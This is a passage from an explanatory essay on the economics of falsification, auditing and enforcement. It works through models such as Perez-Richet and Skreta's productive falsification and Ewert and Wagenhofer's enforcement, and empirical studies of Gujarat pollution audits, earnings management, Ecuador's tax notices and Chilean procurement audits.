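K measures how costly falsification is in general. If K is 2, adding one point to the margin costs 1 unit, so no manufacturer will add more than one point.

If the regulator passes every model with a reported margin of at least 0, manufacturers will falsify the results of models with true margins between −1 and 0, and 100 non-compliant models will pass. She can prevent this by raising the required margin to 1. Non-compliant models then fall more than one point short, so falsifying their results costs more than approval is worth. Of the 200 compliant models, 100 meet the new requirement honestly, and manufacturers falsify the results of the other 100 to meet it. The regulator therefore approves every compliant model and no others.

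Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification". If the manufacturers of the compliant cars were honest, the decision-maker would wrongly reject 100 models. But cheating costs manufacturers about 61 units, nearly a third of what their 200 approvals are worth.

This isn't a reason to make falsification easier. If nobody could falsify, the regulator could move the bar back to 0 and make the same decisions without the waste. Perez-Richet and Skreta proved that costlier falsification never hurts her, as long as she uses the best test for each level of cost. In this example, if her gain or loss from approving a car equals its true margin, the best tests give these results:

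| Cost of falsification K | Compliant models approved (of 200) | Non-compliant models approved (of 300) | Share of the value of perfect decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 160 | 11 | 77% |
| 1.3 | 200 | 8 | 98% |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

When K is 1.3, even setting the bar at the highest possible margin does not deter every manufacturer of a non-compliant car from cheating. The regulator has to approve a few non-compliant cars at random, so that their manufacturers have less to gain from cheating. When K is 1, she also has to reject a fifth of the compliant models. When falsification is free, she learns nothing from the test and rejects every car.

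The theory assumes that one large falsification costs no more than two smaller ones that cover the same distance. It also requires cars to vary by degree in how clean they are. If there were only two types of car, clean and dirty, a test that nobody falsified would work just as well. The regulator must fix the test in advance, but she doesn't have to commit to a decision, because she already prefers to approve the cars that pass.

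Stricter tests are useful against cheating but can be a mistake when people respond by improving. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, studied a principal who uses two tests and wants above all to avoid selecting anyone unqualified. If candidates can only fake their qualities, she should set tests stricter than her real requirements. If they can only improve, she should test for exactly what she requires, and give both tests at once so that nobody can meet one requirement and then abandon it to meet the other.

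### Reports that only hard-working managers falsify

In *Lying to Speak the Truth* by Povel and Strobl (2024), a company's board wants its manager to work hard but can't see whether he does. In one numerical example, hard work raises the chance of a high profit from 1/6 to 5/6. Before anyone knows the profit, the accounting system produces a report that predicts it correctly seven times out of eight. The manager sees the report first and can turn a bad one into a good one. This takes some effort, and the board can make it harder by tightening the company's controls.

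Out of 48 hard-working managers and 48 idle ones, the average numbers are:

| | Hard-working | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| High profit | 40 | 8 |
| High profit and good report, nobody manipulates | 35 | 7 |
| High profit and good report, only the hard-working manipulate | 40 | 7 |

The board learns nothing new about effort from an honest report, because the report only predicts a profit that the board will see later. With or without the report, success is five times as common among hard-working managers as among idle ones. If only hard-working managers falsify bad reports, the ratio rises to 5.7.

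The board can achieve this by paying a bonus only if the report is good and the profit turns out high. A hard-working manager who sees a bad report still has a 5/12 chance of a high profit, while an idle one has a 1/36 chance. If the bonus is £14,400, falsifying the report is worth £6,000 to the hard-working manager and £400 to the idle one. The board therefore sets controls that make falsification cost the equivalent of £400, just enough to deter the idle manager.

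Suppose the board wants to motivate every manager who needs at most £9,800 in extra average pay to work hard. If it bases the bonus on profit alone, the bonus has to be £14,700, and a hard-working manager earns £12,250 on average. With selective manipulation, his average pay falls to £12,000, and an idle manager's falls from £2,450 to £2,100.

These savings are small, and they assume that manipulation does the company no harm. If a high profit is worth an extra £100,000 and manipulation destroys that gain one time in ten, the company loses about £1,000 per hard-working manager, far more than it saves. Povel and Strobl found that the board should then prevent manipulation altogether. The board should also prevent it when effort is so productive that the board wants most managers to work hard, because manipulation would then be common and its total cost high.

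The form of the bonus matters too. If the manager received one bonus for a good report and a separate one for a high profit, an idle manager would gain as much from falsifying as a hard-working one. Any cost of falsifying between £400 and £6,000 separates hard-working managers from idle ones, but the board has to pay the hard-working managers more if the cost is higher. Alonso and Câmara's executive has much less room for error.

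Companies could create such a bonus by paying it after a good report and reclaiming it if profits disappoint. Povel and Strobl cite research showing that the share of large US companies with provisions for reclaiming pay rose from under 1% in 2000 to over 60% by 2013. The rise fits their theory, but boards might have adopted the same provisions just to discourage misreporting.

### When everyone exaggerates

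*Can Audits Deter Performance Exaggeration?* (Mukherjee, Dutta and Anand, 2020) models an entrepreneur who reports a figure such as revenue to an investor. The true figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The cost of exaggerating rises with the square of the exaggeration. The investor commits in advance to a payment for each possible report.

Under the contract they derive, every entrepreneur doubles his figure. Suppose that exaggerating costs the square of the exaggeration, in pounds, and that the investor pays half the square of the reported figure. An entrepreneur whose true figure is 50 reports 100, receives £5,000 and keeps £2,500 after the cost of exaggerating. One whose true figure is 40 could also report 100, but he would have to exaggerate by 60 and would keep only £1,400. He does better to report 80, which leaves him £1,600. The reports therefore rank entrepreneurs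 correctly, and the investor can find each true figure by halving the report, even when the report exceeds 100 and is obviously false.

Exaggeration preserves the ranking because it is equally hard for all entrepreneurs and the investor knows how hard it is. If some could exaggerate more easily and she didn't know which, their reports would reflect a mixture of quality and gaming ability, as Frankel and Kartik describe. Limiting reports to 100 would also lead the best entrepreneurs to submit the same report, so she couldn't rank them against each other.

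Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that audits make exaggeration worse, but this depends on who receives the penalties. Suppose audits catch 40% of those who exaggerate, and the penalty equals what the exaggeration cost them. If a regulator keeps the money, an entrepreneur whose true value is 50 still reports 100. If the investor receives 90% of the money, the entrepreneur reports about 117.

The model also doesn't show that the investor gains from manipulation. She values the company at its true figure whatever the entrepreneur reports, and he accepts any deal that leaves him no worse off than walking away. She could therefore pay everyone nothing, which would remove any reason to exaggerate and leave her better off than the paper's contract does.

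### When a stronger test invites imitation

In *Dynamic Test Design* by Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), manipulation never helps the principal, but the threat of it limits how hard the principal can test. The principal is an employer who has a new worker on probation and doesn't know whether he is good or bad. A good worker always makes an effort, while a bad one can slack or imitate a good worker at a cost. The employer chooses how often, on average, the test produces a result, which is a pass if the worker is making an effort and a fail if he is slacking.

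Suppose that getting the job is worth 1 unit to the bad worker, that losing it is worth −1, and that a year of imitation costs him 1.6. Imitation turns a fail into a pass, so each result he changes gains him 2 units. If passes and fails arrive at the same rate, he will slack only if the number of results per year is no higher than:

cost of imitation ÷ (value of getting the job − value of losing it) = 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8

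| Test results per year | Yearly gain from imitation | Yearly cost | What the bad worker does | What the employer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Slacks | The truth, after 2.5 years on average |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Is indifferent, so may slack | The truth, after 1.25 years if he slacks |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Imitates | Nothing, since both types pass |

The employer can test harder if she looks for only one kind of result. When the bad worker already expects to lose the job, the threat of a fail gives him little reason to make an effort, so she can look intensively for failures. If his prospects are worth −0.44, she can run a test that produces only fails, at up to 2.9 a year, or only passes, at up to 1.1 a year. When his prospects are good, she should look for passes instead, because he has less to gain from a pass.

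Making imitation more expensive raises the limit. If imitation cost 3.2 units a year, the employer could use a test that produced 1.6 results. If it cost 1 unit or less, and probation cost her 0.25 a year, no useful test would be worth the wait, so she would hire or dismiss the worker at once. Deliberate errors in the test don't help her either, because they lead to random hiring and firing without making imitation less tempting.

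Cetemen and Dilmé assume that the employer can't commit to future tests. If she could, she might keep testing at a constant rate even when she was almost certain about the worker.

### What separates these models

In many other models, manipulation only does harm. Frankel and Kartik's principal learns more when ratings are harder to inflate. Povel and Strobl point out that manipulation is an unavoidable by-product of rewarding performance in most earlier work on executive pay, where boards tolerate it because stopping it would also weaken the incentive to work. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Min in which both sides benefit when a sender who could not commit to honest reporting gains some ability to do so.

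| Model | Who chooses the evidence | Who manipulates | What the principal must fix in advance | Can easier manipulation help her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alonso and Câmara | Agent | Managers whose products fail the test | The audit and controls | Yes |
| Lipnowski and colleagues | Agent | Leaders whose banks give in | Nothing | Yes |
| Povel and Strobl | Nobody, the accounts are given | Hard-working managers with bad reports | Pay and controls | Yes |
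| Perez-Richet and Skreta | Principal | Compliant manufacturers who miss the bar | The test | No |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Nobody, the figure is given | Almost everyone, the best most of all | Payments | Not shown |
| Frankel and Kartik | Nobody, the rating is given | Mostly those who are good at gaming | The weight on the rating | Not in the basic model |
| Cetemen and Dilmé | Principal | Nobody | Nothing | No, it limits testing |

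When the agent chooses the evidence, the possibility of manipulation can force him to choose better evidence. When he doesn't choose it, manipulation can help only if it is related to what the principal wants to know, for example when hard-working managers falsify reports and idle ones don't. Manipulation that depends on an unrelated skill only adds noise.

Like Alonso and Câmara's executive, the principal may have to resist changing the rules later. The car regulator, for example, would like to drop her high bar once manufacturers had decided not to cheat. The investing firm doesn't face this temptation, because it has no control over the central bank.

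Southern Water met neither of the conditions under which manipulation can help. The Environment Agency set the sampling rules, and staff had the most reason to stop the flow at works that would otherwise have failed.

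## What happens when the auditor has interests of its own?

The models so far assume that the principal sets the level of auditing. Real auditors decide how closely to look, and many depend on the organisation they are checking for their next contract. Stricter oversight may therefore lead to weaker audits, and extra audits may add little if auditors don't report what they find.

### When a strong enforcer crowds out the auditor

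Many countries have a public body that checks companies' accounts after a private auditor has approved them. Ewert and Wagenhofer (2019), in *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality*, modelled a manager, an auditor and a public enforcer. They found that auditing and enforcement reinforce each other when enforcement is weak, but that strong enforcement can take the place of auditing. In their model, stronger enforcement always reduces manipulation but can make the reports less accurate.

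In the 2016 version, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*, the steps are:

1. A company does well or badly, and its accounting system produces a good or bad figure, which may be wrong. Only the manager sees this figure.
2. The manager earns a bonus for a good report, so he may try to turn a bad figure into a good one. The harder he tries, the more it costs him.
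3. The auditor sees his report and decides how hard to look. If she succeeds, she learns how the company really did and corrects the report.
4. The enforcer checks the published report but can find only the original figure in the books. If the report is better than that figure and the auditor has no evidence to justify it, the manager loses his bonus and the auditor pays a penalty.

The auditor doesn't examine bad reports, because nobody will penalise her for them. For a good report, her best effort gives her this chance of finding the truth:

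P(inflated, given a good report) × f × C ÷ k

Here f is the enforcer's chance of finding the original figure, C is the auditor's penalty and k measures how expensive audit work is. As f rises, the auditor is more likely to be penalised for a mistake, so she works harder. But the manager also inflates fewer reports, so she has fewer to find. Beyond some point the second effect outweighs the first and she works less.

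Take 1,000 companies, of which 800 do well and 200 do badly. The accounting system wrongly gives a bad figure to 80 of the successful companies and a good figure to 40 of the unsuccessful ones. With no enforcement, managers succeed in inflating a quarter of the bad figures. Suppose the auditor's penalty is 40 times the cost of an audit that is certain to find the truth, and the manager's bonus stays the same throughout. Solving the model gives:

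| Enforcer's chance of finding the original figure | Bad figures that managers inflate | Auditor's chance of finding the truth | Reports that are too low | Reports that are too high | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0% | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| 25% | 16% | 24% | 67 | 50 | 117 |
| 50% | 11% | 34% | 71 | 38 | 109 |
| 75% | 7% | 32% | 74 | 35 | 109 |
| 90% | 4% | 21% | 77 | 36 | 113 |
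| 100% | 0% | 0% | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Under perfect enforcement nobody manipulates anything, but the published reports still contain all 120 of the accounting system's own mistakes. The enforcer can't correct these mistakes because it sees only the books. The auditor could correct them, but she no longer looks for them.

The "too low" column shows the second way enforcement can do harm. A third of the bad figures belong to companies that did well, so a manager who inflates one of these makes the report correct by accident. Losing these corrections can outweigh the benefit of enforcement if the accounting system often understates results. Suppose the system gave a bad figure to 240 of the 800 successful companies instead of 80. With no enforcement and no auditing, 260 reports would be wrong, compared with 280 under perfect enforcement.

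The auditor's effort falls to zero in the table because only the enforcer gives her a reason to work in the model. Lawsuits and inspections of audit firms would sustain some effort, but Ewert and Wagenhofer expect their main results to hold even then. The results also require the auditor to learn more than the enforcer. That is plausible where the enforcer checks compliance with accounting rules and the auditor also considers whether the accounts give a fair picture.

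There is some evidence for the fall in manipulation. *Enforcement, Managerial Discretion, and the Informativeness of Accruals* (2021) found that after Germany tightened enforcement in 2005, managers of listed German companies used less discretion in their accruals (accounting entries that don't involve cash).

### Why less bias can mean less useful reports

An auditor may also relax when managers have less reason to lie. Patterson, Smith and Tiras (2018), in *The Interrelation between Audit Quality and Managerial Reporting Choices*, added investors, who decide how strongly the share price should respond to reported earnings. As in Fischer and Verrecchia's model, the manager's incentives are partly hidden, so investors can't simply subtract his exaggeration. In this model, the effect of a change depends on whose incentives it alters:

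| What changes | Exaggeration | Audit quality | Investors' response to reported earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting costs the manager more | Falls | Falls | Weaker |
| The manager gains more from high earnings | Rises | Rises | Stronger |
| Audits get cheaper, or auditors pay more for missed errors | Falls | Rises | Stronger |

Exaggeration falls in both the first and last rows, but reports become less useful in one case and more useful in the other. A regulator who gives managers more reason not to misreport may therefore also need to give auditors a stronger incentive to keep checking reports.

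### Should the auditor's overseer follow a fixed plan?

American accounting firms used to rely on reviewing each other's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved oversight of public-company audits towards inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares simplified versions of the two systems. The peer reviewer is an expert who has some idea of which audits are wrong but can't commit in advance to how much checking to do. The inspector has no such insight but can make that commitment.

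In the model, a company wants to fund a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The auditor approves every good project and some bad ones, and catches more of the bad ones if she works harder. The overseer, who may be a reviewer or an inspector, then checks the approvals. If a check exposes a bad project, the company cancels it and the auditor pays a penalty.

Suppose each project costs £100,000, all of it lost if the project is bad. Checking an approval with near certainty costs the overseer £62,500, and the auditor's penalty is 1.6 times what a perfect audit would cost her. Lighter checks and audits cost much less. For 100 projects, 50 of them bad, the model gives:

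| Type of oversight | Bad projects the auditor catches | Chance that an approved project is good | Wrong approvals the overseer exposes | Bad projects that go ahead | Average loss per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, reviewer has no insight | 15% | 54% | 37% | 26.9 | £34,800 |
| Fixed plan | 19% | 55% | 48% | 21.2 | £34,000 |
| Judgement, reviewer knows the truth 15% of the time | 17% | 55% | 43% | 23.7 | £32,600 |
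| Judgement, reviewer always knows the truth | 32% | 60% | 80% | 6.8 | £20,400 |

The losses include the cost of checking. A reviewer who always knows the truth still needs evidence before she can act, so some bad projects go ahead even though she knows they are bad. Her knowledge makes the auditor work harder, and 60% of approved projects are good.

A reviewer without insight does worse than an inspector because, like the regulator in the inspection game, she can't commit in advance to a level of checking. She ends up checking less than an inspector would, so the auditor puts in less effort.

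In this example, the overseer does better with judgement than with a fixed plan once the reviewer knows the truth more than about 5% of the time, because the reviewer wastes less effort on good projects. But judgement lets fewer bad projects through only when she knows the truth more than about 27% of the time. Between those figures, the overseer would still prefer judgement, even though it lets more bad projects through. Gao and colleagues also found that a fixed plan compares better with judgement when checking takes a lot of effort or when auditors respond strongly to penalties.

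Their comparison concerns the people who check auditors. Binding the auditors themselves to a procedure raises a different problem. In a 2019 model by Gao and Zhang, cited by Gao and colleagues, stricter auditing standards restrict auditors' judgement and discourage them from gaining expertise.

The model also leaves out the possibility that reviewers are lenient with firms that may later review them. Auditors have a similar conflict of interest when the organisations they check can choose and pay them, and outside evaluators of AI companies may have the same conflict.

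### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who should visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules limit how many plants a team can audit and let the regulator ban auditors who file false reports.

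Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

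- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

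Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors in that system had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, and 73% as just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit.

Across all the pollutants, the results were:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
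|---|---|---|
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. For particulates, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just within the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system (standard error 0.10). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Reported pollution was about 0.10 standard deviations higher than under the old system, so anyone who had only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform made pollution worse.

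The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than 1.5 times the limit. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine.

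### Which parts of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether random assignment or central payment would have worked alone.

Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants and to earlier trends. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently had a back-check at another plant, perhaps because they realised that one could happen anywhere.

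Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system. Neither better auditors joining the reform nor a general rise in auditors' incomes can explain that difference.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. If auditors get higher pay but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and report as before. Random assignment won't help much if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

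The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warned that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### More audits or more independent auditors?

Audits deter lying only if they would expose a lie. If Gujarat had ordered twice as many audits under the old system, it would probably have received twice as many readings just below the limit. A principal in that position needs to change whom the auditor depends on before paying for more audits.

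In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) also tested more frequent checks by the regulator's own inspectors, whom the plants didn't hire. They doubled the inspection rate for some plants, assigning the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The extra inspections were also badly targeted, so this isn't a direct comparison of quantity with independence. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated in simulations that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. This fits Gao and colleagues' argument that an overseer with some insight should be free to use it.

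Evidence from Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian mayors appointed the auditors of their own municipal budgets until a 2011 reform introduced random assignment, which took effect at different times in different municipalities. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used this staggered timing to estimate the reform's effects. Once random assignment broke the ties between mayors and auditors, municipalities ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more in taxes.

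The gains were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor, but also larger where auditors had more expertise. An auditor new to the organisation may be more independent but know less about it. For complicated accounts that take a long time to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year.

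## What do people do instead when false reporting gets harder?

Independent auditors make it riskier to report false figures, but the people who produce the figures still have targets to meet. They may change what they do so that the true figure meets the target, or falsify something that nobody checks. Economists call this substitution, and it can cancel some or all of the benefit of tighter control.

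### A manager with two ways to reach a target

Suppose a manager receives a bonus of £48,000 if his company reports a profit of at least £100 million. If the company falls short, he can add false profit, or he can raise the real figure by cutting research and maintenance. Either method involves effort and risk, equivalent to a monetary cost that rises with the square of the amount added. Adding £1 million of false profit costs him £1,000, and adding £2 million costs him £4,000. Raising profit by the same amounts through cuts costs him three times as much, £3,000 and £12,000.

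A manager who is £4 million short does best to falsify £3 million and cut £1 million, at a total cost of £12,000. Now suppose the company tightens its record-keeping, so that falsifying costs him nine times as much. He will falsify £1 million and cut £3 million. This costs him £36,000, which is still less than the bonus, and he reports the same profit as before. If a is the cost of falsifying £1 million and c is the cost of cutting £1 million, the general formulas are:

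cuts = shortfall × a ÷ (a + c)

total cost = shortfall² × a × c ÷ (a + c)

Managers with large shortfalls will give up when the total cost exceeds the bonus. The table covers 100 companies whose profits before any manipulation range evenly from £90 million to £100 million:

| Cost of falsifying £1 million | Cuts by a company £4 million short | Companies that manipulate | Total false profit | Total cuts |
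|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £1 million | 80 | £240 million | £80 million |
| £3,000 | £2 million | 57 | £80 million | £80 million |
| £9,000 | £3 million | 46 | £27 million | £80 million |
| Falsifying is impossible | £4 million | 40 | 0 | £80 million |

In this example, fewer managers manipulate but those who do make larger cuts, so total cuts stay the same. The two effects wouldn't cancel out if more of the companies were close to the target. If all 100 were within £4 million of it, they would all still reach it after falsification became impossible. Their managers would replace each £1 of false profit with £1 of cuts, and total cuts would rise from £50 million to £200 million. If each £1 of cuts costs a company £1.50 later, the net loss would rise from £25 million to £100 million. If all the companies were instead between £5 million and £8 million short, their managers would give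 up and cut nothing.

Once falsification is impossible, every reported profit is true, but an investor still can't tell a company that earned £100 million without cuts from one that needed cuts to raise its profit from £96 million. In the table, reports become more informative because managers can hide shortfalls of up to £4 million, down from £8 million. When all the companies are within £4 million of the target, they all report £100 million before and after the change, so investors learn nothing new about underlying profits. An auditor who might have exposed a false profit will find nothing wrong with accounts that correctly record the cuts.

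This manager replaces one method with the other because he has a target to meet. If he received £6,000 for every extra £1 million he reported, he would falsify £3 million and cut £1 million. Making falsification impossible would leave the cuts at £1 million, because he would have no fixed shortfall to cover. Cuts could still rise if investors responded more strongly to profits they trusted. For example, if the manager's reward doubled to £12,000 per £1 million, he would cut £2 million. In a 2005 model, Ewert and Wagenhofer also found that companies turn to real manipulation when accounting standards get tighter.

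### Stricter auditors and real manipulation

Companies can inflate profits through accruals, for example by setting aside too little for customers who won't pay. They can also change how they run the business. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, developed measures of the second method that many researchers now use. They predict what is normal for a company with given sales in its industry and year, then look for three differences:

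- Unusually low cash flow may mean that the company offered discounts or easy credit to bring sales forward.
- Unusually high production costs may mean that it made more goods than it needed, which spreads fixed costs over more units and makes each sale look more profitable.
- Unusually low spending on research, advertising and administration may mean that it made cuts to raise profits.

Chi, Lisic and Pevzner (2011), in *Is Enhanced Audit Quality Associated with Greater Real Earnings Management?*, applied these measures to 925 yearly observations of US companies from 2001 to 2008. All the companies had a reason to inflate their profits. They had issued new shares, or had met or only just beaten a benchmark such as analysts' forecasts. Chi and colleagues measured an auditor's expertise by its local office's share of audit fees in the client's industry and city.

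Their estimates imply the following differences between clients of an office with a 71% share and clients of one with a 25% share, the upper and lower quartiles:

| Measure | Difference, as a share of the company's assets |
|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | −0.9% |
| Abnormal cash flow | −1.9% |
| Abnormal production costs | +5.5% |
| Abnormal discretionary spending | −5.3% |

All four differences are statistically significant and fit the theory that companies turn to real manipulation when auditors restrict their accruals. But the difference in spending is more than five times the difference in accruals, far more than companies would need to replace the lost accruals, so the measures probably also pick up ordinary differences between businesses. A company may spend little on advertising because its customers already know it rather than because its manager wants to meet a target.

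To address this problem, Chi and colleagues looked at 2,979 further observations of companies with no clear reason to inflate profits. Among these, the link between the auditor's expertise and a combined measure of real manipulation was about a third as strong. That supports the theory, although a pure measure of manipulation should show little or no link in this group. Companies also choose their auditors, so those that hire specialists may differ in other ways.

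Chi and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Cohen, Dey and Lys, who found that US companies manipulated accruals less and real activities more after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act followed several large accounting scandals, which may also have changed how companies behaved, so comparing the years before and after can't isolate the Act's effect. The study also relies on the same kinds of measures. *Earnings Management and Earnings Quality* (2019) repeats a wider concern that researchers can't satisfactorily separate managed earnings from the results of the underlying business.

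British evidence is mixed. *Does Audit Quality Curb Real Earnings Management?*, which covers 145 UK companies from 2010 to 2019, links better audit quality to less of some kinds of real manipulation. But it measures audit quality largely by the independence and expertise of the board's audit committee, and its results for real manipulation as a whole are contradictory. It also cites a 2018 study by Alhadab and Clacher, who found that when companies first sold shares to the public, high-quality auditors limited spending cuts, but the companies manipulated their sales instead.

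### What would happen if nobody could misreport earnings?

Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, studied US companies that had to correct their published accounts. Such corrections are more direct evidence of misreporting than unusual spending or accruals. While these companies were misreporting, their intangible investment, a broad category of selling and administrative spending that includes research, was about 2.5% lower. Companies therefore seem to use misreporting and spending cuts at the same time.

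The researchers then fitted an economic model to data from 1999 to 2015. In the model, each manager owns shares, so he wants his company to invest well, but he also gains from beating average earnings and avoiding large swings in profit. Random accounting errors raise or lower reported profits without affecting cash. The manager can offset these errors by making false entries or changing investment. The researchers estimated that a false report has only a 1.3% chance of being discovered each year.

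Investors in the model see reported earnings but not the company's true value. A better-informed financial intermediary profits from their ignorance, so when earnings are less informative, investors require higher returns, which raises companies' cost of capital.

Tougher penalties for misreporting help at first, because managers falsify less and earnings become more informative. But managers also start to adjust investment more, and beyond a certain point this makes earnings less informative again, even though the reports are more accurate. For the main sample, Terry and colleagues estimate:

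| | Current rules | No misreporting | No incentive to distort earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital | 8.2% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| Change in average company value | – | −5.7% | +2.4% |
| Change in social welfare | – | +0.1% | −0.02% |

Welfare barely changes when misreporting ends, although companies lose value. Managers who can't misreport invest more on average, and other companies benefit from the new ideas that result.

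Terry and colleagues estimate that company value would be highest if the part of the penalty that grows with the size of the misstatement were about 2.3 times its current estimated level, and that social welfare would be highest at about 2.6 times. These estimates therefore don't support weaker enforcement than the United States has now. They also found only small changes in penalties and detection after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though their estimates for the earlier period are imprecise. If the changes really were small, the Act is unlikely to have caused a large shift towards real manipulation.

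The 5.7% loss is much less certain than the case for somewhat tougher penalties, because it describes a world without misreporting, which nobody has observed. The model also predicts an average misstatement of 22% of sales in detected cases, when the true figure is 9%, so it may overstate how much misreporting managers would have to replace. It assumes that managers' pay schemes stay fixed, although a board could respond by removing the earnings target.

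*Non-GAAP Reporting and Investment* examines unofficial profit figures, which companies calculate in their own way and publish alongside the official ones. In its estimated model, managers' freedom to distort these figures worsens investment and lowers companies' value by just under 1% on average. Limiting false reporting could therefore improve investment instead of making it worse.

### When Ecuador checked revenues but not costs

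People can also replace one false figure with another. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had reported less revenue than other records, such as their customers' reported purchases, showed. It asked them to correct their tax returns for 2008 to 2010. Those years were over, so the companies could change only what they reported.

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that only 11% to 19% of companies notified of a discrepancy in their reported revenue filed a correction, depending on the year of the return. Those that increased their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the notice included the tax authority's own revenue figure, but only 36 cents when it didn't.

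They also increased their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The company tax was on profit, so almost nothing more was taxable. For each dollar of discrepancy in the notices that gave a figure, reported profit rose by:

0.93 × (1 − 0.96) = about 3.7 cents

The companies that filed corrections would have owed about $23 million more in tax if they had all matched the authority's revenue figures and left their reported costs unchanged. The notices actually raised about $2 million.

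Many companies seem to have chosen their extra costs to cancel the extra revenue. The two increases often matched closely, even when they ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and companies most often changed "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. Forgetfulness is also unlikely to explain the original returns, since 28% of the companies that received notices had reported no revenue at all. Some of the extra costs may still have been genuine, because Carrillo and colleagues found that some companies leave out real costs as well as revenue, perhaps to look smaller and avoid attention.

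The notices therefore gave the authority better information about revenue but little new information about profit. It could have learned more by auditing costs too, but the notices were supposed to save it the expense of full audits. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments in this position could allow companies to deduct only costs that are easy to verify.

### When Chile audited auctions more closely

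An audit can change behaviour even if nobody was lying. Public bodies in Chile can buy goods and services through competitive auctions or by awarding a contract directly to a supplier. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that audits made public bodies use fewer auctions. Competition between suppliers fell, and small, local and existing suppliers became more likely to win contracts.

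Gerardino and colleagues compared public bodies just above and just below a cutoff that affected their chance of an audit. Bodies so close to the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so this comparison is stronger evidence of cause and effect than one between companies that chose different auditors. It covered only medium-risk bodies in 2011 and 2012, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

The audits gave officials a reason to avoid auctions. Auctions have more steps for an auditor to examine, and they received more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts. Auditors also found twice as many infractions in them. The rate of infractions per check was no higher, but an official who wanted a clean audit was still safer with a direct contract. In interpreting this response, Gerardino and colleagues note that procurement officers see the consequences of an infraction as severe.

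*Can Audits Backfire?*, a Cato Institute brief by the same researchers, points out that the shift away from auctions goes against the aims of the purchasing rules that the audits are supposed to enforce. An earlier version of *Distortion by Audit* also reported suggestive evidence that prices rose, but the summary of the published version leaves this out. The cost to taxpayers is therefore less certain than the shift itself.

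A count of infractions could mislead the government here. If officials replace auctions with direct contracts, auditors will find fewer infractions even if nobody follows the rules more carefully. Comparing infractions per check or examining direct contracts as closely as auctions would remove some of this distortion.

### When does substitution cancel the gain?

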